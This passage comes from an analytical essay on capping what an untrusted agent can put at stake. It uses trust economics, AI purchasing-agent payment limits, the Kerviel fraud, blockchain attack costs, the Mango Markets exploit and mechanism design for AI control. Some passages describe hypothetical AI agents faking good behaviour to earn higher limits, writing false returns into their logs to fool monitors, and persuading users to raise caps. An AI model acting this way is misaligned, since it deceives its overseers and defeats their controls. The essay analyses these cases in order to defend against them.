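Economists have studied a version of this problem. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They jointly choose how much is at stake, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and the trustworthy and untrustworthy types separate quickly. Two trustworthy partners can make cooperation work however pessimistic they are at the start. A grant abstract on the same idea, listed on Grantome, gives a reason for starting small, which is that someone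 with nothing to gain from a lasting partnership may be tempted to betray it early, when there is little to take. Its example is arms reduction, which countries usually carry out in phases because if one side cheated on a single huge agreement, the result would be disastrous for the side that kept its word.

This answers the objection only if the ceiling rises slowly enough that a dishonest agent gives itself away on a cheap order instead of waiting for a larger one. Suppose the agent plans a single theft, after which the company will shut it off, and there is a 10% chance each quarter that the company replaces it before it can act. If a clean quarter raises the ceiling from €100 to €250, waiting is worth 0.9 × 250, or €225, so the agent waits. If the ceiling rises by only 10% a quarter, waiting is worth €99, so the agent does better by stealing €100 now. At that pace the ceiling takes 17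 quarters, more than four years, to reach €500. An agent that is sure it won't be replaced has a reason to wait however slowly the ceiling rises.

The company also has to stick to its schedule. Watson contrasts the quick separation in the 2002 model with the outcome in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999), where partners can revise their plans. After six good months, a purchasing manager will probably want to raise the ceiling ahead of schedule, which would benefit a patient agent.

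A ceiling still caps the loss if the agent's good behaviour was an act, which is the better reply to the objection. An agent that has waited three years for a €500 ceiling can divert €500 with one order. If it places 50 orders a month and the company reviews them monthly, it can divert up to €25,000 before anyone looks. The company can calculate that amount in advance without knowing the agent's intentions.

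This reply holds only while the company can afford the worst case. If a loss of €25,000 would be bearable, a good record is a fair reason to move from €100 to €500 per order, but a poor one to move to €50,000. Beyond what the company can afford to lose, it needs evidence about the monitor, for instance from fraudulent orders that its own staff plant among the real ones. These planted orders measure the detection probability directly, and the agent cannot improve the result by behaving well.

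Another option is to keep the stakes flat. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, a forum post on cooperation without a government to enforce it, suggests replacing one exchange of a million dollars with a long series of $10 exchanges. Anyone who cheats gets $10 and loses the rest of the deal. Flat stakes also remove the incentive to wait, because stealing later gains no more than stealing now. A company could similarly split a large purchase into small deliveries and pay for each one after it arrives. This costs more in freight and paperwork, and it doesn't work for goods that can't be divided.

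### Limits on AI purchasing agents

Payment systems for AI agents mostly let the user set the limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses a digitally signed mandate to record what the user has allowed. For purchases made while the user is absent, the mandate can include a price limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date, and it can require the user to confirm the basket before the agent pays. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. In both designs as first published, the amount comes from the user's instructions or the basket the user approved, not from measured fraud.

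European law already has similar tools for payments in general. Customers can keep a list of trusted payees and pay them without the second proof, but they need that proof to add a name to the list. They can also approve a batch of payments at once, with a code that covers only the total amount and the payees they specified. Either arrangement would suit a company that wants its agent to reorder parts from five known suppliers. But the list alone doesn't limit the amount, so the company would need a separate cap.

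The new EU regulation would let customers set such a cap, per payment or per period, for each payment method. The Portugal Brief notes that the bank could not change the cap on its own. Under the text from the Council of the EU, raising it remotely would require strong customer authentication. By default, an increase made through an app or by phone would take effect only after four hours. Customers could shorten or switch off this delay, but that change would also be delayed.

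The delay is meant to stop a fraudster who persuades a customer to raise the limit and then empties the account immediately. It would be just as useful against an agent that talks its user into a higher cap, or that controls the user's phone and can complete the second proof itself. The user would have four hours to notice the change and reverse it, as long as the warning goes somewhere the agent can't intercept it.

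The user's cap limits how much the agent may spend, while the provider's exemption limits which payments may skip the second proof. Suppose a company caps its agent at €300 per order and pays by card through a provider with a fraud rate of 0.05%. For orders up to €250, the provider may decide not to ask for the second proof. That decision rests on the fraud record of all the provider's customers, which is weak evidence of how the agent behaves because nearly all of them may be people shopping for themselves.

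Even a provider that had handled agent payments for years would have an incomplete record of agents' mistakes, because the fraud rate counts only unauthorised and fraudulent payments. If an agent stays within its cap, uses a permitted merchant and buys 200 brake pads that don't fit, the payment may well count as authorised. The company would then have to recover the money from the merchant, the agent's developer or an insurer that covers such mistakes, and the provider's fraud rate would stay the same.

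## Société Générale, 2008: a trading limit that was cheap to evade

Payment ceilings work partly because the provider sees the true amount of each payment. A bank's trading limits may instead apply to a figure the bank calculates from its traders' own entries. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up a position of about €50 billion on a desk with a limit of €125 million. Closing the position lost the bank €4.9 billion.

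### How a bank delegates to its traders

A bank lets a trader commit its money within a mandate, which defines what the trader may buy and sell and for what purpose. The bank also limits the positions or losses a trader or desk may run up. The desk's manager follows the trading daily. Other departments record the trades, confirm them with the other party, reconcile the accounts and compare positions with the limits. In the terms of the purchasing example, the trader is the agent, the managers are the overseer and these departments are the monitor.

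Kerviel became a junior trader in 2005, after working in the departments that process and check trades. He dealt mainly in turbo warrants, a type of option that customers buy to bet on a share or an index. He had to cover each bet with an opposite position, so the bank earned its margin whichever way the market moved. If a desk has bought €500 million of index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) and sold €450 million of equivalent ones, its net position is €50 million, and a 10% fall in the index costs it €5 million.

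The limit applied to the whole desk's net overnight position. It was €75 million until January 2007 and €125 million after that, according to the 2012 appeal ruling quoted by France's highest court for criminal cases (Cour de cassation, 2014). When the desk exceeded the limit, the risk department emailed the traders and their manager, who were supposed to cover or close the excess.

### A hedge that did not exist

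Kerviel bet on the direction of the market and entered false trades that seemed to offset the real ones. The bank's systems combined the real and false trades and showed a small net position. He removed the false trades before anyone confirmed or settled them, then entered new ones. Société Générale's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), reconstructs how the hidden positions grew.

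| Date | Hidden position | Multiple of the desk's limit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | €140 million | 2 |
| 24 January 2007 | €850 million | 7 |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion | 21 |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion | 45 |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion | 224 |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion | 240 |
| 31 December 2007 | none in index futures | – |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion | 392 |

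The fraud began in mid-2005 and lasted about two and a half years, but the positions exceeded a billion euros only in the last twelve months. That growth began in the month Kerviel's manager left. The bank didn't find a successor until April, and in March Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main trading account.

By the end of 2007 he had made a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. He then bet on rising share prices, with a position about one and a half times the bank's capital of €31 billion. Prices fell, and the bank closed the position between 21 and 23 January, losing €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit. The €125 million limit did not cap the loss, which could have exceeded €18 billion if the bank had held the position until October 2008, according to an analysis cited by the appeal court.

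### What a false entry cost

The limit was low, and the bank enforced it against positions it could see. On 24 October 2007 the risk department reported by email that the desk had exceeded the limit by €10 million because of overnight positions in three shares, and Kerviel replied to confirm the breach. A week later his hidden position in index futures was €30 billion. He told the investigating judge that if he hadn't masked his positions, the bank would probably have made him cut them.

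Deceiving the monitor took little more than typing false entries into the bank's system. The French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire (2008), found that traders on the desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades. A project to end this had not yet reached the desk. The inspectors counted 1,071 false entries, including those that hid Jérôme Kerviel's profits. If each took ten minutes, the deception required about 180 hours of work, or €18,000 at €100 an hour. The inspectors thought that keeping up the false entries was probably a heavy workload, so the true cost may be several times higher, though still far below the €125 million trading limit.

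More importantly, the deception cost did not rise with the amount hidden. A false trade of €7 billion takes no longer to enter than one of €7 million, and a trader who had learned to hide €100 million could hide €30 billion in the same way. Under the plain rule that stakes should not exceed the deception cost, the bank would have had to keep far less than €125 million at stake. But no limit, however low, would have helped, because if the bank had lowered it to €10 million, the trader would only have needed a slightly larger false hedge.

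Kerviel's own gain was small compared with the bank's loss. The courts found that he took no profit from the offences, and the inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled money. He did stand to earn a larger bonus, because the €43 million of earnings he declared for 2007 included some of the hidden gains. He asked for €600,000 and was due to receive €300,000. The bank's loss was about 8,000 times the amount he asked for. An incentive limit based on the trader's gain would therefore have borne almost no relation to how much the bank could lose.

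The penalty could not close that gap. The appeal court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. The Cour de cassation upheld the conviction in 2014 but overturned the damages because the lower court had ignored the bank's faults. In 2016 another appeal court cut the damages to €1 million. Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank* quotes that court's finding that the bank's failings had "a major and decisive role". A trader can't repay billions, so demanding them deters him no more than demanding everything he owns. Banks can insure some of the remaining loss with fidelity bonds, which cover employee dishonesty, but the bonds don't make false entries harder to write.

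Before the large positions began, Société Générale could have discovered how little effort the deception took. Its internal auditors had already found weaknesses in the computer system and recommended tighter checks on confirmations, changes and cancellations. According to the Commission bancaire, the corrections came late because the bank underestimated the risk of fraud in activities with little market risk. Without having to guess which trader might be dishonest, a tester with a trader's access could have entered a false hedge, watched whether the desk's net position fell and recorded how long it took anyone to challenge the trade.

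### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. They defined an alert as an email exchange about Kerviel's trades that involved a control department and revealed an anomaly. One alert came from Kerviel himself, who queried the size of his brokerage bill. The inspectors linked 25 alerts indirectly to the fraud and found no link for ten. They linked the other 39 directly, but only one of those led to the discovery.

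In June 2007 the accounting department noticed differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the books of Société Générale and a subsidiary. The next month another department noticed a €7 billion trade with no real counterparty. In most cases the staff followed their procedures, which required them to resolve the discrepancy but not to verify the trader's explanation. The market risk department, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed them to recurring recording problems. It informed Kerviel and his managers and made sure that the figure went back to normal, which a new false entry could achieve as well as a real correction.

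An alert helps detect a false trade only if the follow-up exposes it. Suppose the controls flag half of all false trades, and asking the trader exposes one flagged trade in twenty. The probability of detecting a false trade is then 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. Flagging every false trade would raise it only to 5%. If staff instead phone the supposed counterparty, and this exposes nine flagged trades in ten, the probability rises to 45% with the original alerts.

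If the deception cost is €18,000 and the trader counts a prison sentence and a lost career as a €5 million loss, the incentive limit is about €147,000 with the original alerts and €282,000 with twice as many. With phone calls it is €4.1 million, the only one of the three limits above the €600,000 bonus that Kerviel wanted.

The record also suggests that the alerts were not independent chances to catch him. If each of the 39 had had an independent 10% chance of exposing the fraud, the chance that the first 38 would all fail would have been less than 2%. But he explained most of them himself, and he learned which answers worked. The inspectors found that he varied his methods, which meant he dealt with the same controller less often. The Commission bancaire noted that the bank had no way to spot a large number of anomalies linked to a single trader. A controller who could reasonably suspect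 a mistake in one odd trade would have had reason to check further after seeing thirty from the same account.

Questions still had some effect, because they forced Kerviel to invent documents, including seven forged emails, and because his answers could contradict each other. In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where he traded many of his futures, asked the bank about his strategy. In one letter, it mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts on the German DAX index, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The compliance department asked Kerviel for an explanation and sent it to his manager, who did not react. Neither the department nor the manager compared the explanation with Kerviel's trades.

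The alert that exposed the fraud relied on data that Kerviel could no longer change. He had been able to clear an earlier alert. On 7 January 2008 the risk department saw an unusually large exposure to one counterparty, which came from eight false trades. A staff member asked Kerviel about it and later admitted not having understood the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the daily report, and the department closed the alert.

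On 8 January, however, the accounting department had received a copy of the data for a separate calculation of the bank's capital requirements. When staff ran the calculation a week later, the eight trades were still in it. They questioned Kerviel for three days. On 17 January he named a different bank as the true counterparty, and the next day he supplied a forged email as proof. On Saturday 19 January, Société Générale called its contact at that bank and learned that the trades were fictitious.

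Kerviel's defence was that his superiors knew what he was doing and let him continue because he was making money. If so, the bank had tolerated his trading rather than been deceived about it. Some evidence supported this. His manager had allowed unauthorised bets that he closed on the same day. He also declared €25 million from trading on the bank's own account, and the inspectors could trace only about €3 million of it to legitimate business. His lawyers argued that anyone could find the positions in the bank's system in three clicks. A bank employee replied that only someone who knew what to look for could find them that way among a year's 100,000 futures trades.

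The appeal court rejected the defence, partly because Kerviel would have had no reason to hide his trades and a €1.4 billion profit from people who already knew about them. That reasoning seems right for the large positions. But the tolerance of smaller bets probably still made deception easier, because colleagues who saw him trade large amounts assumed he would close the position by evening.

### Checking the order before it leaves

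A bank can also place the limit between the trader and the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without going through the broker's controls, so a faulty trading program could commit the broker to far more than the client could pay for.

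The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or give clients access to one. They must have automatic controls designed to reject any order that would take the client or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, before the order reaches the market. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these financial checks, so a client can't substitute its own. The broker must review the whole system regularly, and its chief executive must certify it every year.

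The rule would not have covered Kerviel's trades, because it governs securities in the United States and he traded index futures in Europe. A similar check would have affected him much earlier than the desk's limit did. A €125 million ceiling on total purchases and sales, with no deduction for hedges, would have stopped the purchase of 6,000 contracts after about 625, at the price implied by the Eurex letter. False hedges in the bank's books would have made no difference, because the check would have counted the orders themselves.

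A gross ceiling restricts honest traders more than a net limit does. In November 2007 the desk legitimately hedged a single purchase of warrants with €112.5 million of futures, so a €125 million ceiling would have left hardly any room for a second one. A ceiling of €500 million on Kerviel's account might have been more practical, and would still have kept his position to about a hundredth of the €49 billion he reached. The Commission bancaire criticised the bank for having no limits on gross or intraday positions, although it accepted the bank's argument that a net limit can be suitable for tracking market risk.

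The broker's check covers only the orders that pass through that broker. A client with accounts at five brokers, each with a $100 million threshold, can build a $500 million position without any of them rejecting an order. A broker that can't see a client's hedge elsewhere may also reject an order that reduces the client's risk. The check doesn't establish whether a permitted order fits the trader's mandate. Under a €500 million ceiling, a trader could still make a forbidden bet of that size and lose €50 million if the market moved 10% against it. The rule also lets each broker choose its own threshold, so a careless broker can set one that rarely stops an order.

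A trading limit has no effect unless it can stop orders. On 1 August 2012, after the rule had come into force, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the account that received the trades had a gross position limit of $2 million, but the firm had not linked it to any automatic control that would stop further orders. When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. No one had falsified a report; the limit was in a different system from the one that sent the orders.

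### Limits on reports and limits on actions

The desk's limit restricted what Kerviel could report without attracting attention, whereas a check before each order restricts the trading itself. If an agent supplies the number that the overseer compares with the limit, it can either reduce the risk or change the number, so the limit holds only if changing the number is not worthwhile for the agent. If the limit instead blocks the action, the agent has to defeat the block, for example by getting the broker's passwords or finding another route to the market. The overseer then needs to know how hard that would be.

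A limit on a reported figure can also work if someone other than the trader writes the report. Fimat, the subsidiary that cleared Société Générale's trades on Eurex, sent the bank a daily statement of the deposits required for each account. One account covered only the trading centre that Kerviel used, and in early November 2007 it required up to 60% of the deposits that his division had to pay Fimat's Frankfurt office. The false trades he entered in the bank's system did not reduce the deposits on his real ones. The staff who received the statement were responsible for covering the total and never examined the individual accounts. A limit on deposits per account would have used figures the bank already had, although it would have worked only after each trade.

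The same distinction applies to an AI agent that writes its own activity log. Suppose a company limits its purchasing agent to €10,000 of outstanding orders, net of returns, and a monitor reads the total from the agent's log. A misaligned agent can order €200,000 of parts and stay within the limit by adding a few lines of text that record €190,000 of returns that never happened. If asked about the returns, it can make up an explanation just as easily. The company would do better to take the total from the bank's payment records, confirm returns with the suppliers and keep a copy of the log that the agent cannot edit. It should also set the €10,000 limit on the payment account and count a return only once the refund has arrived, so that the agent can't spend more by recording false returns.

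## Blockchains: the value secured against the cost of an attack

At Société Générale, one trader could change the bank's records in a few minutes. A blockchain is a shared record designed to be expensive to change. It has no manager who approves or reverses entries, and anyone may help maintain it. People trust the record because rewriting it would cost more than an attacker would gain. Its designers therefore have to estimate the cost of an attack and compare it with the potential gain.

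### A record without a manager

Bitcoin is a list of payments copied across many computers. New payments enter the list in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Record-keepers called miners compete to add the next block by searching for a number that solves a puzzle. The number takes an enormous amount of computation to find but almost none to check. The winner receives new bitcoins and the fees for the payments in the block. Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old payment has to redo the computation for that block and every later one. If two versions of the list circulate, the computers accept the one that took the most computation to produce.

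That last rule takes the place of a manager, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose an attacker sends $6 million in bitcoin to an exchange, which waits for a few more blocks and then pays out $6 million in dollars. Meanwhile, the attacker, who has more computing power than all the honest miners combined, secretly builds a longer version of the list in which the same coins went to another of the attacker's accounts. When the attacker publishes this version, it becomes the record, and the attacker has both the dollars and the coins.

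Nobody can overrule such a majority, and nobody can easily punish it because miners are anonymous. The detection probability and the penalty are therefore both zero, and the plain rule applies.

### What honest record-keeping has to cost

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025, derives the price of this protection in three steps.

The first step is about honest miners. Let P be the payment for each block, N the amount of computing power at work, and c the cost of running one unit of it for the time one block takes. Anyone may join, so new miners keep arriving until there is no profit left:

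Nc = P.

If a block pays $1 million, miners together spend about $1 million on electricity and machines to produce it.

The second step is about the attacker, who has to match the honest miners' computing power for as long as the attack lasts. If that is T blocks, the attack costs NcT. It does not pay as long as this exceeds the gain G:

NcT > G.

The last step puts P in place of Nc:

PT > G, or P > G/T.

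The total payments to honest record-keepers during an attack must exceed what the attacker could gain. If the attacker could gain $6 million and the attack lasts six blocks, the payments must be more than $1 million per block.

This simple form leaves out luck. An attacker with a bare majority may need a very long time to get ahead, and one with a huge majority wastes money. Budish calculates that the cheapest attack spanning six blocks uses 1.57 times the honest miners' power and takes about 7.5 blocks on average. It costs as much as 11.7 blocks of honest payments, so payments of about $513,000 per block would be enough.

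The attacker's own rewards change the figure much more. When the attacker's version becomes the record, the attacker collects the payments for its blocks. In the simple example, the attacker spends $6 million on computing and gets $6 million back in block rewards, so the attack is free. Paying miners more doesn't help, because it raises the attacker's costs and rewards by the same amount.

Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero if the attacker computes as cheaply as honest miners, the puzzle does not get harder during the attack and the coin keeps its price. He regards this as a benchmark, since real attackers would face some friction. With only a little friction, the required payment to miners is still large. If computing costs the attacker 20% more than it costs honest miners, mining rewards cover five sixths of the attacker's spending, and the required payment is $5 million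 per block instead of $1 million. If the costs are equal but the coin loses a tenth of its value, the required payment is $9 million. Payments to miners are public, but nobody can look up an attacker's efficiency or how far an attack would lower the coin's price.

### Why the cost grows as fast as the stakes

Bitcoin miners earned an average of about $250,000 per block in the years before Budish's 2024 draft. Budish's standard case is an attack that spans twelve blocks, or two hours. The cheapest such attack costs as much as paying honest miners for 20 blocks, so $250,000 per block deters a gain of up to $5 million, before counting the attacker's rewards. To deter a gain a thousand times larger, the system would have to pay miners a thousand times more.

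| Gain to deter | Payment per block | Payment per year | Cost per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $2.6 billion | $25 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $263 trillion | $2.5 million |

Deterring an attack worth $40 billion would cost about as much as the world produces in a year. The last column assumes 2,000 transactions per block, which share the cost equally regardless of their value.

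The cost rises this steeply because money that miners spent last year does nothing to stop an attack today. By contrast, a shop buys its safe once and uses it for years, and the same police force protects every shop in town as long as burglars don't strike everywhere at once. The threat of prison also deters people who are never prosecuted. Budish puts American spending on police, prisons and courts at about $300 billion a year, and the cost of trust in the country's financial system at no more than 0.1% of the sums it moves.

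Waiting longer before releasing goods or money makes the protection cheaper, because the attacker has to keep the attack going for longer. If an attack has to last a day, the same $250,000 per block deters one that would gain about $44 million, and if it has to last a week, about $275 million. A week's wait is practical for a large bank transfer but not for a sale in a café. A company that holds its purchasing agent's large orders for a day gains similar protection only if deceiving the monitor for a day costs more than deceiving it for a minute, which is probably not the case with a forged quotation.

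### Deposits that an attacker can lose

Defenders of blockchains reply that an attacker would lose more than the running costs. Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else, and Budish estimates that all of these chips together were worth about $12.5 billion. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's machines would become worthless. He estimates that counting this loss makes the same payment to miners about 2,500 times as effective, which may explain why nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin by the time he wrote.

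This protection depends on a price collapse that would also ruin honest owners, and anyone who had bet on the collapse would profit from it. It is also unclear whether prices do collapse after an attack. Attackers rewrote the record of a smaller coin, Ethereum Classic, three times in August 2020. Its coins were worth a total of $860 million the day before the first attack, $840 million before the second and $760 million before the third. Prices move for many reasons, but those figures would have given an attacker little reason to expect a crash.

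A forfeitable deposit is meant to punish only the attacker. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, has used such deposits since September 2022. Its record-keepers, called validators, lock up coins as a deposit and approve blocks by signing them. A block becomes final only when holders of at least two thirds of all deposits have signed it. Suppose the deposits total $90 million. Two conflicting final blocks would each need signatures from holders of $60 million, so holders of at least $30 million must have signed both. The double signatures identify them, and the system destroys their deposits, so a $6 million theft would cost the attackers at least $30 million.

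In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) work out when such targeted punishment is possible and find two situations in which no design can guarantee it.

In a network whose honest participants may go offline for a while, an attacker with half the resources can build a separate version of the record in secret and publish it later. Newcomers can't tell which half was attacking and which was offline, so a rule that punished the attackers could equally punish honest participants. In a network where messages may be delayed for an unknown time, an attacker with a third of the resources can show different records to two groups of honest participants and sell its deposits before the groups compare records.

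Targeted punishment can work if honest validators are always active, delays have a known maximum and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. The wait to withdraw deposits must also be longer than an attack could stay hidden. In the example, an attacker with $59 million loses at least $30 million for double signing. That leaves the attacker with at most $29 million against the honest validators' $31 million, so the honest majority can restore the correct record. An attacker with $60 million can finalise blocks alone, and so can withdraw the guilty deposits before anyone confiscates them. An extra $1 million in deposits can therefore reduce the attacker's penalty from at least $30 million to nothing.

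*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) models many separate validators who each want to make money. It finds that deposits alone do not provide security in proportion to their size, even when the gain from an attack is tiny compared with the deposits. The validators who could carry out the attack also control the process that would punish them. The model is idealised and leaves out any fall in the coin's value, which could still deter attackers. The paper suggests that outside enforcement, for example by a court, may be the only effective remedy after such an attack. An overseer who relies on a penalty should likewise make sure that the agent has no part in enforcing it.

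Deposits do even less to prevent some other kinds of harm. An attacker with more than a third of Ethereum's deposits can stop blocks from becoming final by not signing. Validators may also go silent for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, so the system reduces their deposits only slowly. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum for a day would cost the attacker 0.09% of the honest validators' deposits, and halting it for two weeks about 20%. If honest validators had deposited $60 million, a day's halt would cost about $54,000, compared with at least $30 million for double signing.

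### Mango Markets, October 2022

A blockchain can also run programs, called smart contracts, that lend money without a loan officer. These programs need outside facts, above all the price of the borrower's collateral, and they get them from data feeds called oracles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can guarantee that a figure comes from a particular source but not that it is correct.

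Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform of this kind. It priced its own token, MNGO, using several exchanges where few people traded it. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg put about $10 million into two accounts there and built a position that would gain if MNGO rose. He then bought MNGO on those exchanges until the price multiplied. The platform counted his paper profit as collateral and let him borrow against it.

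The SEC's announcement of charges, *Avraham Eisenberg* (2023), puts the sum he took at $116 million, while Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) gives $110 million. Even if his purchases on other exchanges had cost as much as the money in his accounts, and he had lost all of it, he would have taken out more than five times what he put in. The exchanges really had traded MNGO at the higher price and the oracle reported it correctly, but the check failed because that price was cheap to move.

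Eisenberg argued that he had only done what the platform's code allowed. A jury convicted him on three charges, but on 23 May 2025 a federal judge in New York vacated the convictions for fraud and manipulation and acquitted him of wire fraud. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors had not shown that any essential part of the conduct took place in that court's district. On wire fraud, the judge also found no material misrepresentation. The Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry him on the two vacated charges.

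The judge did not fully accept the argument about the code. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that what Mango's software permitted had no bearing on whether the defendant's trades on other platforms were lawful. Still, a lender who had counted on a criminal penalty to deter such an attack would have overestimated the protection, because the penalty depended on where the case was tried and on whether borrowing from a program involves making a false statement to it.

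### Capping loans by the cost of moving a price

Some lending systems now cap the total that users can borrow against a given token. One way to set the cap is to estimate what it would cost to move the token's price. Let K be the cost of multiplying the price by m, after the attacker has resold whatever can be resold, and let L be the share of a token's apparent value that the system lends. To borrow an amount B, the attacker must pledge tokens with a true value of B/(Lm) and will abandon them afterwards. The attack does not pay as long as the loan is no larger than the two costs together:

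B ≤ K + B/(Lm), or B ≤ K/(1 − 1/(Lm)).

The second form holds when Lm is greater than 1. Otherwise the loan is worth no more than the abandoned tokens, and the attacker gains nothing.

Suppose a system lends half of a token's apparent value. If an attacker can raise the token's price fivefold for $3 million, the cap for that attack is $5 million. If raising it threefold costs $1 million, the cap for that attack is $3 million. The system's cap is the lowest of these results, as with the purchasing agent's forgeries.

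Unlike the overseer of an AI agent, this lender can estimate the main cost of an attack before making any loans. Exchanges publish the offers to sell at each price, so anyone can add up how much it would cost to buy every MNGO token on offer below, say, three times the current price. The lender also knows the sum at risk, because it sets that amount.

But the offers can disappear when trading thins out. Suppose four fifths of them go over a holiday. Tripling the price now costs $200,000, so the cap ought to be $600,000. If it is still $3 million, an attacker can pledge tokens worth $2 million, spend $200,000 on moving the price, borrow $3 million and make a profit of $800,000. A cap based on average trading is too high on days when trading is thin, and the attacker can choose to attack on one of those days.

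An attacker can also fake the market depth that the lender relies on by placing large sell offers for weeks and withdrawing them just before the attack. This resembles an agent behaving well to earn a higher ceiling, except that the attacker doesn't need a record of honest dealing, only offers that nobody is likely to accept.

A lender can base the cap on the thinnest trading of the past few months and use a price averaged over several hours, so that an attacker has to hold the price up for longer. Both measures also have drawbacks for honest users. The lower cap reduces how much they can borrow on ordinary days, and the averaging makes the system slow to register a real fall in the value of its collateral.

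The estimate of K can also be too high because an attacker may profit from the price rise itself. Eisenberg's position on Mango gained from the rise his purchases caused, and someone with a similar bet elsewhere could recover the whole cost of the purchases. An attacker can also exploit several lending systems at once if they use the same price. With five such systems, a $3 million cap at each allows $15 million of borrowing for a single payment of $1 million, plus the abandoned tokens. Together the caps make the attack profitable, even though each may look safe to the lender that set it.

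### Bribing the people who judge AI agents

*AgentCity*, whose deposit condition was described at the start, applies the same kind of accounting to AI agents with different owners. The agents propose and vote on rules for a task, and these rules become smart contracts. Software carries out the work under those rules, humans judge the results, and owners are sanctioned if their agents misbehave. The blockchain makes the rules and the record of actions hard to alter, but a human adjudicator can still accept bad work, so bribing adjudicators may be much cheaper than rewriting the record.

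Suppose that bribing enough adjudicators costs between 67% and 80% of a mission's value. On a $100,000 mission, an attacker who can take the full value would spend $67,000 to $80,000 on bribes and make a profit of $20,000 to $33,000. Under the plain rule, the mission should expose no more than the bribe would cost. A $100,000 mission could still go ahead if the owners released the money in stages, so that no single decision by the adjudicators put more than $67,000 at risk.

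Another check could close the gap, depending on how the attacker pays. If the attacker has to pay the bribe in advance, a one in three chance that somebody else stops the mission makes a $67,000 bribe unprofitable. *AgentCity* includes an automatic freeze on suspicious work that needs no human decision and could provide part of that chance. But if the adjudicators are paid only on success, a failed attempt costs the attacker nothing, so the risk of being stopped won't deter it unless failure is certain. Deterring it with a one in three chance of being stopped would also require a penalty of about $66,000, for example through a bond like those some designers propose for AI agents.

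A fixed percentage also makes sense only if the bribe grows in proportion to the mission's value. That would be reasonable if adjudicators had to put up deposits in proportion to the value they judge. But if three adjudicators would each accept $20,000 whatever the case, bribing them costs 60% of a $100,000 mission and only 6% of a $1 million one. The cost of deception would then stay the same as the stakes rose, as it did with the false entries at Société Générale.

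The calculation also assumes that bribery is the cheapest way to get a bad result approved. In *AgentCity*, a system-provided agent called the Regulator inspects the process and prepares briefings on the evidence. It has no deposit to lose. Human-written contracts restrict what it may do and others can audit its actions, but the design largely assumes that such agents are reliable and leaves removing that assumption to future work. An attacker who misled the Regulator, or placed false evidence where it would look, could lead honest adjudicators to the wrong decision without bribing them, and an estimate of the cost of bribery would not measure the cost of that attack.

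*AgentCity* also assumes that most owners are reasonable and restrain their agents. One person who controls many of the agents, or several owners who collude, could weaken that assumption without bribing anybody. All the missions also share one ledger. If it records a thousand missions worth $100,000 each, an attacker who can rewrite it may gain up to $100 million at once. Rewriting the ledger therefore has to cost more than $100 million, however expensive it is to bribe the adjudicators of any single mission.

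## Economic models: how much to permit an AI whose alignment is unknown

The overseer of an AI agent can't directly observe what the agent wants or whether it showed its full ability in a test. Economists have begun to study this problem with mechanism design, the theory of writing rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and have aims of their own. Of three recent models, one caps the size of an AI's actions, another restricts how often it may act and what it sees, and the third requires it to pass tests before it starts work.

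### A cap on an AI that wants too much

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris, considers an AI that knows the right action but prefers a higher one. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the AI sees it. The AI's favourite action is θ + b, where b is its bias. The overseer's payoff is minus the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 lowers the payoff four times as much as an error of 0.1.

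For a purchasing agent, θ could be the right size of an order on a scale from $0 to $10,000. An agent with a bias of 0.25 would prefer to spend $2,500 more than the right amount on every order.

The overseer can't change what the AI wants but can forbid any action above a cap, ā. The AI then takes θ + b if that is below the cap, and ā otherwise. The cap therefore makes a difference only when θ is above ā − b. At the bottom of that range, the capped action is still too high by b. At the top, where θ is 1, it is too low by 1 − ā. Raising the cap slightly makes the excess worse and the shortfall smaller. Added up over the whole range, the overseer's payoff changes at the rate

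(1 − ā)² − b².

This is positive when 1 − ā is larger than b and negative when it is smaller. The best cap is therefore ā = 1 − b, which is lower for a more biased AI. For caps between b and 1, the overseer's average payoff is −āb² − (1 − ā)³/3 + 2b³/3. With a bias of 0.25, the options compare as follows, where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Rule | Overseer's payoff | Typical error in an order |
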